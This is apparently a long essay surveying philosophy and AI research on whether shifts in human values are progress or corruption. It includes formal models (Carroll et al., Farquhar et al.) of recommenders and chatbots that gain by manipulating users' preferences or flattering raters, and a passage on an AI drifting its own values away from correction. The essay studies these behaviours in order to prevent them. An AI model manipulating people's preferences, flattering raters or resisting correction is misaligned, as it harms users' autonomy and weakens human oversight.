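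Christman later replaced his historical conditions with a hypothetical test of whether people would feel alienated from a value after sustained reflection on how they came to have it. Weimer objects that people's present minds would determine their reactions, so Beth and Manson might react alike. The same problem would arise if a company changed a whole population's values, because people could learn exactly how the company had done it and feel grateful.

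A good history is not enough either. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to learn what addiction is like. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous, but by then cannot get rid of the craving. Although she acquired the craving autonomously, she no longer has it autonomously. A society could end up in the same position if it freely adopted an implant and then found that nobody could undo its effects.

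For people's values to be their own, Mele requires only that they lack a certain kind of bad history. He doesn't require a good history because of imaginary beings such as Athena, who springs into existence with a complete set of values and the ability to drop any of them. Her values might be her own even though she has no past. Checking for a bad history is also more practical for evaluators, because they could look for a short list of bad processes without tracing the full history of every value.

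### When an origin undermines a conviction

Dismissing a belief only because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*, a term coined by the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. The Blog of the APA's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives the example of rejecting smoking bans because the Nazis introduced one. The argument fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and people would have found that evidence without the Nazis. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Amia Srinivasan writes that people hold all their beliefs partly because of accidents such as when and where they were born. If an accidental origin were enough to discredit a belief, every belief would be discredited.

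But some origins clearly matter. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species is native to Australia), but you no longer have any reason to hold it. An argument that undermines a belief by explaining where it came from is called a *debunking argument*.

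Probability helps to separate the pill from ordinary accidents of birth. How much a person's conviction is worth as evidence depends on how likely they were to become convinced if the belief was right, compared with how likely they were if it was wrong:

odds that it is right, given the conviction = prior odds × P(convinced if right) / P(convinced if wrong)

The pill would have produced the belief whether it was right or wrong, so the last fraction is 1 and the conviction is not evidence for the belief. An honest inquiry convinces people more often when a claim is right than when it is wrong, so the fraction is above 1 and the conviction is some evidence that the claim is right.

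The political philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about a case between these two. As a student at Oxford, he accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which are true because of how the world is. Students at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, mostly rejected it, and Cohen thought he would have too if he had studied there. He had similar doubts about the Marxism he grew up with. According to a reviewer in the New Left Review, he proposed that it is irrational to keep such beliefs after realising that a different upbringing would have instilled rival ones. The reviewer thought this went too far, since few people would call their beliefs irrational because an opposing argument they had never heard might be equally strong.

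In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) doubts that a belief's origin itself explains much of the trouble in cases like Cohen's. He notes that a cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. For example, he believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. Cohen's belief is not shown to be unreasonable by the fact that he would have accepted the distinction even if it were false. The same is trivially true of anyone whose belief is in fact false, and some false beliefs are reasonable, such as one based on a rare misprint in a careful newspaper. White suspects that the trouble comes largely from disagreement. If equally capable people at Harvard reject the distinction, Cohen has a problem regardless of why he went to Oxford.

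Investigating origins can still be useful after a shared shift, because a cause can undermine a conviction even when nobody disagrees. It does so if it would probably have produced the conviction whether or not the conviction was right. The pill, for example, would be just as troubling if everyone had swallowed one. This reasoning also fits Vavova's principle about independent reasons for doubt. Some philosophers would let Cohen keep his belief as long as he had met his own standards of reasoning, but that test is weaker here, since a shared shift might have lowered those standards too.

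### Evolution and the values of AI systems

Sharon Street defends constructivism, the view that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, partly with an evolutionary argument about values in general. Knowing moral truths would not obviously have helped people reproduce, so if those truths were independent of people's attitudes, natural selection would have led people to them only by a remarkable coincidence. Vavova's reply to evolutionary arguments applies to realists who accept that this would be a coincidence and give up on moral knowledge, rather than to Street.

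An argument against every value cannot show that a recent change was corruption, because it counts equally against the old values and the new ones. Narrower arguments are more useful. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves but not why some believe in universal benevolence, so it undermines only self-preference. François Jaquet argues that prejudice against other species comes from tribal instincts.

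Dale and Saad apply this to someone choosing the values of a powerful AI system. If an argument debunked all human values, the designer could not avoid the problem by telling the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction also takes a value judgment. Less ambitious arguments might rule out some values, change how much weight others get, or affect whose preferences count. For example, if people dismiss the interests of digital minds only because human ancestors had no chance to cooperate with any, that is no reason to leave such minds out of a vote. Even beliefs about which voting procedure is fair might have survived because they helped groups cooperate.

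The AI system could also encounter debunking arguments. After learning to discard tribal prejudice, it might also discard the special importance of friends and family. It might seek out debunking arguments that move its values in a direction it already favours, so that its values change greatly through steps that each seem reasonable. It might also notice that its human makers shaped its values for reasons unrelated to truth. Dale and Saad think designers could not keep such arguments from a highly capable system, and that the system should err towards changing its values too little while remaining open to correction.

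Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. As a test, designers might give a made-up evolutionary explanation of why people think early death is bad to a utilitarian member, a deontologist (who believes in strict duties) and a defender of common-sense morality. The members would then vote on killing someone to gain a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would block it. They suggest using three copies of GPT-4, but copies of one model are hardly independent. The proposal also protects whatever values the members start with, so it would help little if those values were already corrupt.

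### Hard cases

People can acquire good values by bad means. After 1945 the Allied occupiers of Germany licensed newspapers, replaced schoolbooks and removed many Nazis from public office. Germans had little power to stop this, so any change in values it caused looks illegitimate by Ammann's criterion, though hardly anyone wishes it undone. West Germans could later debate their new values freely, and their continued support was better evidence for those values than their agreement under occupation. A bad origin is therefore a reason to re-examine a value but not to reverse it, because forcing people back to their old values would be a second illegitimate change.

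A commenter on Ammann's account tried several rules for judging drugs and found a problem with each. Changing someone's values by acting directly on their brain seems wrong when it is done by heroin or an iron rod through the skull, but a rule against it would also exclude antidepressants, which can change what people care about. Requiring that patients take the drug voluntarily does not deal with a patient who has a severe reaction nobody warned them about. Requiring that they also know the result in advance would still permit Gandhi to take pills that would make him want to murder.

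Mele's two conditions handle ordinary antidepressant use better. An antidepressant bypasses the patient's reasoning, but most patients can stop taking it with a doctor's help and see what they think then. The drug may even restore some of the control over their minds that depression had taken away. The conditions are less helpful when a drug's effects are permanent and the patient was too ill to weigh them beforehand.

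Nobody chooses their first values, and young children cannot assess what their parents teach them. A strict requirement that people determine their own values would rule out every upbringing, including Daniel's. A more workable standard is whether an upbringing leaves people able to question it later. By this standard, the homeschoolers of the year 3000 have a worse upbringing than children who can read what they like. But many families that consider themselves open-minded also keep some views from their children, and it is unclear how much filtering is too much. Ammann planned to test her own account on parenting and education for similar reasons.

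The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A salesman's commission matters when he vouches for a car, because buyers are relying on his word, but it doesn't affect whether an argument he gives is valid. Listeners often take an argument's premises on trust, however, and a speaker with an interest in the outcome can pick the true premises that suit him and omit the rest.

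Listeners can ask whether the speaker would have argued equally well for the opposite conclusion if that had benefited the speaker more. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment would have argued for either side, so its success in persuading someone was very weak evidence that their new rating was better. Suppose a skilled persuader convinces 90 percent of listeners when right and 60 percent when wrong. If a claim starts with a 50 percent chance of being true, the fact that a listener was convinced raises that chance only to 60 percent. Listeners have better evidence if they can check the argument themselves or hear an equally skilled opponent.

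### Whether the standards have shifted too

People judge the process that changed their values by standards that are themselves values, and these can change too. Many parents and teachers once considered beating a proper way to teach children right from wrong. A society used to AI persuasion might likewise call it education and consider people who avoided it deprived. Ammann accepted a version of this point when a commenter suggested that leaders had taught people jingoism and employers had taught them to value careers. She replied that people can never fully escape their local ideology and can only look for processes that sometimes push them beyond it.

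People may also judge a process by whether they like its results. Kevin Tobia found that people were more likely to say someone had become a different person after a change for the worse than after a change for the better. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* warned that this bias might make people too willing to let the state alter minds in ways they approved of. Mele's examples produce a similar contrast. Readers tend to excuse a kind person whom manipulators turn into a killer overnight. In another example, Phil, a generous man, wakes up after secret brain surgery newly convinced that people deserve praise for good deeds, and spends the morning building a house for charity. Mele expects few readers to deny him credit. But the surgery left Phil's generosity unchanged, which may better explain why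 readers would give him credit.

Explanations of why other people hold their views are especially open to abuse. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines how people dismiss what others tell them by calling them biased, and asks how often this can justify keeping one's own opinion. After a shared change in values, people could dismiss earlier generations in the same way, attributing every old objection to fear or ignorance without asking what produced their own confidence.

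People who disagree about what is valuable may still agree about which ways of changing someone's values are acceptable. A devout Catholic and an atheist want children to grow up with different beliefs, but both would object if a company secretly drugged the water to instil either set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar hope that reasonable people with different outlooks could accept a modest standard of autonomy. The agreement is not complete, since some communities value obedience above independent thought, but it probably extends to rejecting secrecy, drugging and threats.

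People could also write down such standards before a shift, in terms that later investigators could apply without sharing the founders' other values. A list written in 2026 might include the following questions.

| Question | Evidence that investigators could check later |
|---|---|
| Did people know who was trying to change their values? | Advertising contracts and the instructions companies gave their AI systems |
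| Could they refuse without losing work, medical care or family? | Laws, prices and interviews with people who refused |
| Could they stop or reverse the change? | Medical studies and the number who tried and succeeded |
| Could they hear the case against it? | Logs of what media companies and AI advisers filtered out |

These questions are easier to answer than whether people in 2046 care about strangers in the right way, and an answer of "no" would mean much the same to people with old or new values. But companies would have to keep the records, and somebody would still have to care about the answers. People who had come to admire the company that changed them might see no reason to examine its records.

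The list would also miss any corruption that happened openly. In Dearnaley's story, people choose each genetic edit knowingly and freely. Only the third question would reveal a problem, because children inherit edits that they cannot undo, and even that question would reveal nothing if the edits were reversible. Judging a change by its causes therefore exposes manipulators much better than it detects drift. In cases like Finley's, investigators would also have to estimate what people would have come to value without the influence, a baseline that researchers have tried to define mathematically.

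## Mathematical models of influence on preferences

An AI system can please people by giving them what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. To detect such a change, evaluators have to estimate what people would have wanted without the system's influence. To prevent it, designers must also decide whether the system should serve people's old preferences or their new ones. Researchers have built mathematical models of both problems, mostly with one person and one AI system.

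### A judge whose standards change

Engineers usually train an AI system to earn a high score from a fixed rule, known as a reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule change as the person changes. Their model has five parts:

- The *state* is the situation outside the person, such as which videos are available.
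- The *cognitive state*, written θ, is everything within the person that affects how they judge the AI, including their preferences, beliefs and moods.
- The *actions* are what the AI can do at each step.
- The *transition function* is the probability of each possible next state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- The *reward functions*, written *R*θ, are the scores that a person in each cognitive state would give to each action.

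A reward function also covers hypothetical cases. Someone who dislikes conspiracy theories can score an AI today for showing them such theories in a future where they have become a believer.

In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to expose Bob to conspiracy content. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; otherwise, he returns to his natural state. Bob scores these actions very differently depending on which of the two states he is in.

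| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Score from natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Score from influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI tries to maximise the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, which is the sum of *R*θ*ₜ*(*aₜ*) over all steps *t*, where θ*ₜ* is his cognitive state at step *t* and *aₜ* is the AI's action. Bob starts in his natural state, so he gives the first piece of conspiracy content −100 points. He gives every later piece 100, because the first one has made him a conspiracy theorist. Over two steps, the AI gets a higher total by leaving him alone, with 20 points against 0. Over three steps, it gets a higher total by influencing him, with 100 points against 30, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100.

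Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, since natural Bob gives −100 to conspiracy content even if his later self would enjoy it. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the AI would keep him one under the same rule. If he recovered by chance, the AI would influence him back, ignoring his new objections. Asking for his preferences periodically might not help, because he will ask for more as long as the influence continues.

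Serving a person's initial preferences can even give the AI a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would push him to become a poet, and he would then hate it. The AI would still encourage him to continue, because it serves his initial preference for being a poet.

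### The same numbers in another story

Most readers will side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues then tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want. After exercising, she feels energetic and is glad the AI nudged her. She now wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she will object at the time.

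Many people would trust energetic Diana over tired Diana, though some would call the nudging paternalistic. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat Diana's and Bob's cases alike, so it cannot make the AI nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. If the rule were changed to favour the initial self, the AI would leave Bob alone, but it would also stop nudging Diana off the couch.

One could object that a complete model would include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. The relevant details include how the influence worked, such as whether Bob knew what the AI was doing and could have stopped it. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the model cannot directly represent a person's wishes about how their preferences should change.

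### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for judging an AI's actions. One uses the person's initial preferences, which represent their earlier self, and another uses their final preferences, which represent their later self. A third uses a "privileged" set of preferences, which could represent an idealized self.

| Rule | What the AI does if Bob starts in his natural state | Main weakness |
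|---|---|---|
| *Real-time*: score each step by the person's preferences at that step | Influences him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| *Final*: score every step by the preferences the person ends with | Influences him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| *Initial*: score every step by the preferences the person starts with | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever the person wanted at the start |
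| *Natural shifts*: score by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving people's preferences, and can still change them |
| *Constrained real-time*: use real-time scores, but forbid any change that would not have happened without the AI | Leaves him alone | May allow little except doing nothing |
| *Myopic*: consider only the next step | Leaves him alone | Misses long-term harm and makes the AI less capable |
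| *Privileged*: use one chosen set of preferences throughout | Depends on the preferences chosen | Someone has to choose them |
| *ParetoUD*: act only if no version of the person would have preferred inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Existing systems resemble some of the worse rules. A recommender system that tries to maximise clicks over a long period is close to the real-time rule. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. This is more like the final rule, and it can reward a chatbot for flattering or misleading the rater. Both comparisons are rough because they simplify how the systems learn.

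Making an AI short-sighted removes some bad incentives but creates others. An AI that planned only one or two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob, but it might show users clickbait, which gets a click now but loses their trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

ParetoUD, which the authors devised, is the most cautious rule. A plan π is *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

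expected score of π under *R*θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under *R*θ, for every θ

Among the plans that pass, the AI must pick one that it could not improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The rule allows influence that every version would welcome, but it gives each version a veto, including versions that only manipulation could produce. If an AI could turn Bob into someone who hated kindness, this possible Bob could block kind actions even if the AI never created him.

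Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules risk either unwanted influence or excessive caution. They don't prove that no better rule exists, and their examples are deliberately simple. But the examples assume that the designer knows every reward function exactly. Real designers would also have to estimate these functions, which makes the result more worrying. Carroll and colleagues think the model could be extended to a society by replacing one person's reward functions with a group's combined preferences. In that model, if everyone became a conspiracy theorist together, the real-time and final rules would count the change as a success.

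### Measuring the distance from a safe path

A designer who cannot say which preference changes are good might still ask the AI to stay close to changes that seem harmless. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a three-step method for doing this in systems that choose what to show people online.

The designer first trains a model of how people's preferences change, using records of what they were shown and what they chose. This model can predict how preferences would change under a new recommender before anyone uses that recommender.

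Next the designer picks some *safe shifts*, meaning paths of change that they trust not to be especially harmful. One option is no change from a user's initial preferences. Another is *natural preference shifts*, which ideally means how a person's preferences would develop if they could see and digest all the available content for themselves. Nobody can observe that, so the paper uses how preferences would change under random recommendations as a proxy.

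The last step is to measure how far a recommender takes people from the safe path, and penalize it. Let *uₜ* be a list of numbers describing a user's preferences at step *t*, and *xₜ* a list describing the item they choose. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written *xₜ* · *uₜ*, tells us how much the user values the item. The distance is

*D* = the expected sum over all steps of (*xₜ* · *uₜ* − *xₜ* · *uₜ*ˢᵃᶠᵉ)

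One measure of influence on preferences is how much more people value what they chose than they would have if their preferences had followed a path considered safe. If someone rates a video 8 but would have rated it 3 on the safe path, that step adds 5 to the measure.

Suppose the designer subtracts one third of the distance from initial preferences and one third of the distance from natural shifts. Two thirds of the user's current rating then cancels out, leaving

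⅓ (rating by current preferences + rating by initial preferences + rating by natural preferences)

The penalized recommender therefore has to find items that all three versions of the user would like. Carroll and colleagues gave the three ratings equal weight in their experiments.

They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. They compared recommenders that planned ahead, with and without the penalty, by adding up the ratings over each simulated user's whole history.

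| Preferences used to rate the chosen items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized recommender drove users' preferences towards one spot, where their choices were easier to predict. The distance between the shifts it caused and natural shifts was 8.58 (7.49 − (−1.09)), and the penalty cut this to 0.71. The penalty also reduced current satisfaction by about 30 percent, which a company that earns money from engagement would probably consider a large loss.

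The penalized recommender was trained on these measures, so it was bound to do well on them if training worked. The method also passed a harder test, in which the recommender had to learn from a model of users instead of the simulated users themselves. The three ratings added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the same model gave an estimate of 7.17 for the unpenalized total, so a designer relying on it would have ranked the two recommenders correctly while badly underestimating the harm.

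The simulation also simplified the problem in several ways. The users started with similar preferences, which then changed according to a rule borrowed from economics. The authors assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, though their estimates remained fairly accurate when this assumption was somewhat wrong. They also designed the setting so that manipulation would be rewarded. Finally, they used "preferences" to mean whatever drives a person's immediate choices, which may have little to do with the person's lasting values.

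The formula also misses any change that doesn't affect people's ratings of the items they choose, because it compares only those ratings. A recommender that showed someone only cookery videos could make them crueller without increasing the formula's distance, as long as they liked the videos just as much.

### Removing the incentive to change people

An AI might be less dangerous if it had nothing to gain from changing people, even if it still changed them by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this idea to "delicate" parts of the world, such as political beliefs, where a good outcome is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily cause a bad one.

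An ordinary AI judges an action by all its effects, including the rewards it gets because people have changed. A *path-specific objective* leaves out rewards that come by way of the delicate part. If *U* is the total reward, *a* an action and *Z* the person's preferences, the two scores are

ordinary score = *U*(*a*, *Z* as *a* would make it)

path-specific score = *U*(*a*, *Z* as a default action would leave it)

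In the paper's example, a robot has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns it 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. A path-specific robot calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so pushing them would not increase that reward, and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific robot will take the short path.

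This flexibility is usually convenient, but it limits the protection against corruption. A path-specific AI would have no reason to corrupt people's values, but if something else corrupted them, it would serve the new values as readily as the old.

Designers have to estimate what preferences people would have after the default action. The most principled way is to predict how people would change under some trusted policy. If that is too hard, they can use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually change, or assume preferences stay fixed. In general, experiments alone can't establish these effects over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

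Farquhar and colleagues tried all three methods on simulated users who became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. Each method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and none noticeably reduced the recommender's accuracy. The drift continued because good recommendations showed users more of what they already liked, which strengthened those tastes even though the recommender had no incentive to strengthen them. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides, but they know of no way to prove it.

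Random recommendations also caused some drift in this simulation. This complicates Carroll and colleagues' natural preference shifts, which use random recommendations to represent having no recommender. Choosing at random removes the recommender's judgment but leaves the influence of the catalogue. If AI systems had written most of the catalogue, people's "natural" preferences would be those of people who consumed mostly AI-written material.

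### Setting limits on influence

More recent work tends to accept that AI will change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form many of their preferences through the tools they use, so no design is neutral. They think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They would instead let a system act in ways it estimates will improve people's wellbeing, within limits on how it may change people.

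Two of these limits have a mathematical form. *Inner coherence* restricts how much conflict the system may cause between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values. At each step, designers would measure how much these layers differ in the actions they favour, and keep the total over time below a threshold. *Reflective endorsement* restricts how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back with the preferences they have at the end.

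These limits would catch a system that fed someone's cravings at the expense of their family life, or left them full of regret. A thorough conversion could stay within both limits, because Bob would feel little conflict and have no regrets. Kanwal and Tran also want people's beliefs to stay well grounded and their preferences protected from manipulation, and these requirements would have to provide most of the protection in Bob's case. Their proposal is a sketch, and choosing the thresholds would take further value judgments.

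Influence can also be part of the training method. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to make people's stated preferences fit the mathematical model that an AI uses to learn from them. In a task with a known correct reward, this could make the AI's conclusions more accurate, and researchers can check whether it does. Moral values have no known answer to check against, so a better fit might only mean that people had learned to give the answers the model predicts.

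### Whether an uninfluenced society can serve as a baseline

Several of these methods depend on knowing what would have happened without the AI, which can be unclear even for a single system. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to define inaction for a recommender. They chose showing ordinary news and admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary. They advise more caution about influence when inaction is especially hard to define.

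Dearnaley goes further, objecting that once superintelligent AI is part of every institution, it is far-fetched to ask how people's values would be changing in the same society without any AI. He concedes that a superintelligent system might work this out, but strongly suspects that it couldn't, and doubts that people would want it to stay out of their decisions anyway.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to remove. If we remove the AI and everything it made possible, we get a poorer society with different medicine and different work. Its people might value other things simply because they faced other problems. Dearnaley thinks much past moral change was a useful response to new circumstances. If we remove the AI but keep the wealth and the medicine, we have to invent another source for them, and people's values might depend on which source we invent.

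An uninfluenced path would not necessarily be a good one either. People can come to favour army rule without AI influence. If an AI adviser had persuaded slaveholders to free the people they enslaved, the distance formula could have flagged that as a large departure from the natural path. Such a baseline can help show that a system caused a change, but, like an archive, it cannot show whether the change was corruption.

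Researchers can sometimes observe the baseline directly if they ask a narrower question. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment conducted before the 2018 US elections, in which people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater wellbeing. But these people still lived among Facebook users, so the experiment could not measure how Facebook had changed the country.

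Removing one system at a time could also miss a shift that many systems cause together. Suppose that consulting any AI adviser lowers people's concern for strangers by two points on a ten-point scale, and that ten companies offer similar advisers. If one company shut down, its customers would switch to another, and their concern would still be two points lower. Each company could then correctly show that people's values would have been the same without its product. To measure the joint effect, researchers would have to remove all ten advisers at once. If AI had already reshaped the whole society, they would again have to describe what that society would have been like without AI, which Dearnaley thinks nobody can do.

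## Deciding whether a disagreement with the past shows progress or corruption

A conflict between people's present values and an older or separate reference shows that something changed, but not that it changed for the worse. Moral progress also conflicts with older values, as the abolition of slavery did.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a society's values changed in 100 ways over a century, and that by some agreed standard 70 of the changes were improvements and 30 were corruptions. Historians use a survey from the start of the century to judge whether people at that time would have accepted each change. Those people would have rejected 60 percent of the improvements, since many of these overturned things they believed, and 90 percent of the corruptions. That is 42 improvements and 27 corruptions, so learning that they would have rejected a change raises the chance that it was a corruption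 from 30 percent to only 39 percent. Learning that they would have accepted a change is more informative, because only 3 of the 31 such changes were corruptions, which lowers the chance to about 10 percent.

Investigators could also look into what caused each change. Suppose they find a suspicious cause, such as secret manipulation, behind 20 percent of the improvements and 70 percent of the corruptions.

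| | Improvements, out of 70 | Corruptions, out of 30 | Share of flagged changes that are corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier people would have rejected the change | 42 | 27 | 39% |
| The change had a suspicious cause | 14 | 21 | 60% |
| Both | 8.4 | 18.9 | 69% |

The last row assumes that the two checks err independently. That would be false if, for example, the founders had listed causes as suspicious because they tended to produce changes the founders disliked. In the extreme case, earlier people would have rejected every change with a suspicious cause. Both checks together would then flag 14 improvements and 21 corruptions, and the old survey would add nothing to the investigation of causes. Even with independent errors, 11 of the 30 corruptions would be missed by at least one check.

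The result also depends on how many of the changes were corruptions. If only 10 of the 100 were, a change that failed both checks would have a 37 percent chance of being corruption, and if 50 were, the chance would be 84 percent. Nobody can count the corruptions without being able to tell them from improvements. Evaluators need a way to judge a particular change, or some reason to think that value changes are usually for the better.

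### Explaining why the earlier view failed

In *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (2012, first published in 1977) starts with everyday shocks, such as that of a man who thought his colleagues valued him until his employer suddenly fired him. Discussing Hamlet, who faces a similar shock, MacIntyre argues that such a person needs a new story about his life. It must explain both how he could sensibly have believed what he did and how it misled him so badly.

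*Explanation and Practical Reason* (Taylor, 1989) applies this idea to moral disagreements. People with very different outlooks may share no standard for judging both, but Taylor thinks they can still ask whether moving from one outlook to the other makes sense as a gain in understanding, and whether the opposite move would. His model is the change from Aristotle's physics to Galileo's. Aristotelians held that nothing moves without a mover, so they could not explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. They knew this was a problem and looked in vain for something that pushed the ball. Physicists who accepted inertia could explain both the flight and why the search had failed. Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of where Galileo had gone wrong.

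One of Taylor's moral examples is the public torture and execution of a parricide in the eighteenth century. Spectators already thought pain was bad, but many also believed that a horrible crime disturbed the order of the cosmos and that only a horrible punishment could restore it. When people found good reason to abandon that picture of the cosmos, they lost this justification for inflicting so much pain. A spectator could have followed the argument from things he already believed. Taylor acknowledges that the decline of the old cosmology was only one cause of the change.

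Sometimes the earlier people need not have been mistaken. Klenk and van de Poel mention research linking changes in sexual morals to the availability of contraceptives. Someone from 1850 might accept that a strict rule made sense when sex carried a high risk of pregnancy but makes less sense now.

Taylor's approach can expose some corruption. He observes that the Nazis never openly rejected the ban on murder. They claimed exceptions to it, saying that their victims were not really human or were a mortal danger to everyone else. Anyone who accepts the ban can examine those claims and find them false. But a change that directly weakened people's concern for others, as the pills did to Gandhi, would need no such excuses, so there would be no false claims to expose.

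A corrupted outlook could also include a good explanation of the earlier one. Conspiracy theories usually come with an account of why most people don't believe them. If an AI system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he could explain in detail how the newspapers had fooled him before. The earlier Bob is supposed to be able to accept this explanation, but he would probably reject it. After a shared shift, though, nobody with the earlier outlook would be left to ask. Evaluators would have to guess what their ancestors would have found convincing, and could easily overestimate how convincing their own explanation would have been.

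In other cases, each side can explain the other equally well. The political couple Davies imagines came to see their early love as naive. At twenty, they could just as plausibly have attributed their later coolness to years of ambition. Taylor's comparison does not settle which side was right.

Taylor thinks some changes of mind need no comparison of this kind, because they consist of correcting an error. A person might remove a contradiction, clear up a confusion or notice something relevant that they had ignored. Taylor's example is Pete, who screams at his parents and constantly feels cheated. Pete half-consciously believes that the eldest child is owed more. Once he recognises this belief, he rejects it, and he is confident that he has grown up a little.

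The same experience could accompany a change for the worse. A persuasive chatbot might convince a generous woman that her generosity was only a confused wish to be liked, and she might feel the same relief as Pete. Removing a contradiction also doesn't determine which belief should go. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) repeats an example of a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat. If he finds no relevant difference between the two, he can become consistent by condemning both practices or neither. Hopster notes that demands for consistency could equally lead people to narrow their moral concern, and that societies have often done so.

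The approach is most reliable when the earlier view rested on a factual claim that people can check without sharing either side's values. Opponents of equality for women often said that women lacked the necessary abilities, and Taylor points out that trying equality proved them wrong. He claims only that such arguments can show that a later view is better than the one it replaced, not that the later view is correct. He also allows that argument may be unable to settle some disagreements, and admits that people today barely understand what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs.

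### Evidence from long moral trends

If most past changes were improvements, a new conflict with the past would be less worrying. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that history shows real improvement. Over several centuries, opinion turned against slavery, torture, wars of conquest, colonial rule and the exclusion of women from politics. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.

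Huemer gives three reasons why these moral changes do not look like random drift. They all fit one outlook, which he calls liberal and which consists of recognizing people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence. They have continued in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. He thinks the best explanation is that the liberal outlook is correct and people have gradually been discovering this.

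In Huemer's account, each generation includes some people who are slightly less biased than the rest, though even they cannot get far from the views they grew up with. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once his position had become normal, reformers could extend toleration further. Huemer expects reformers to prevail because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to have more influence, as writers, professors or political leaders. But articulate and influential people can also spread a mistake, so the reformers' greater influence does not itself favour truth.

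Critics reply that a shared cause could produce the same trend without any discovery. Hopster argues that Huemer's examples are not independent. Slavery was often racist, so campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped, and the end of empires helped democracy to spread. Countries also influenced one another through imitation, pressure and negotiation, as they did over the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Many became richer, healthier and more industrial at about the same time. People had disputed the morality of slavery long before they abolished it, and Hopster cites historical work suggesting that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a practical alternative.

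Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about wealth in the blog post *Testing Moral Progress*. The values Huemer describes tend to be more common in richer countries, and they tend to jump when a country's wealth does. Hanson also objects that rational learners should not change their minds in a predictable direction. If they could foresee that further evidence would make them condemn executions more strongly, they should already do so. This objection is weaker because the people in Huemer's account are biased and can take only small steps away from their culture, which would produce a steady trend.

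Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, suggests that self-interest and empathy were the main causes of the trend called moral progress. He cites evidence that hunter-gatherer bands prevented any man from dominating the others, and argues that farming later allowed rulers to impose harsh hierarchies. Most people disliked being exploited and resisted when they could. As societies became safer and richer, people also found it easier to sympathise with others. Cofnas thinks natural selection explains empathy without objective moral truths, so he concludes that the trend supports neither side of the debate about whether such truths exist.

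Even if Cofnas is right about the causes, those causes may still count in favour of the changes. When women demanded the vote out of self-interest, their complaints were evidence of what it was like to live without it. Anyone who thinks harm to women matters can use that evidence without first settling whether moral truths are objective.

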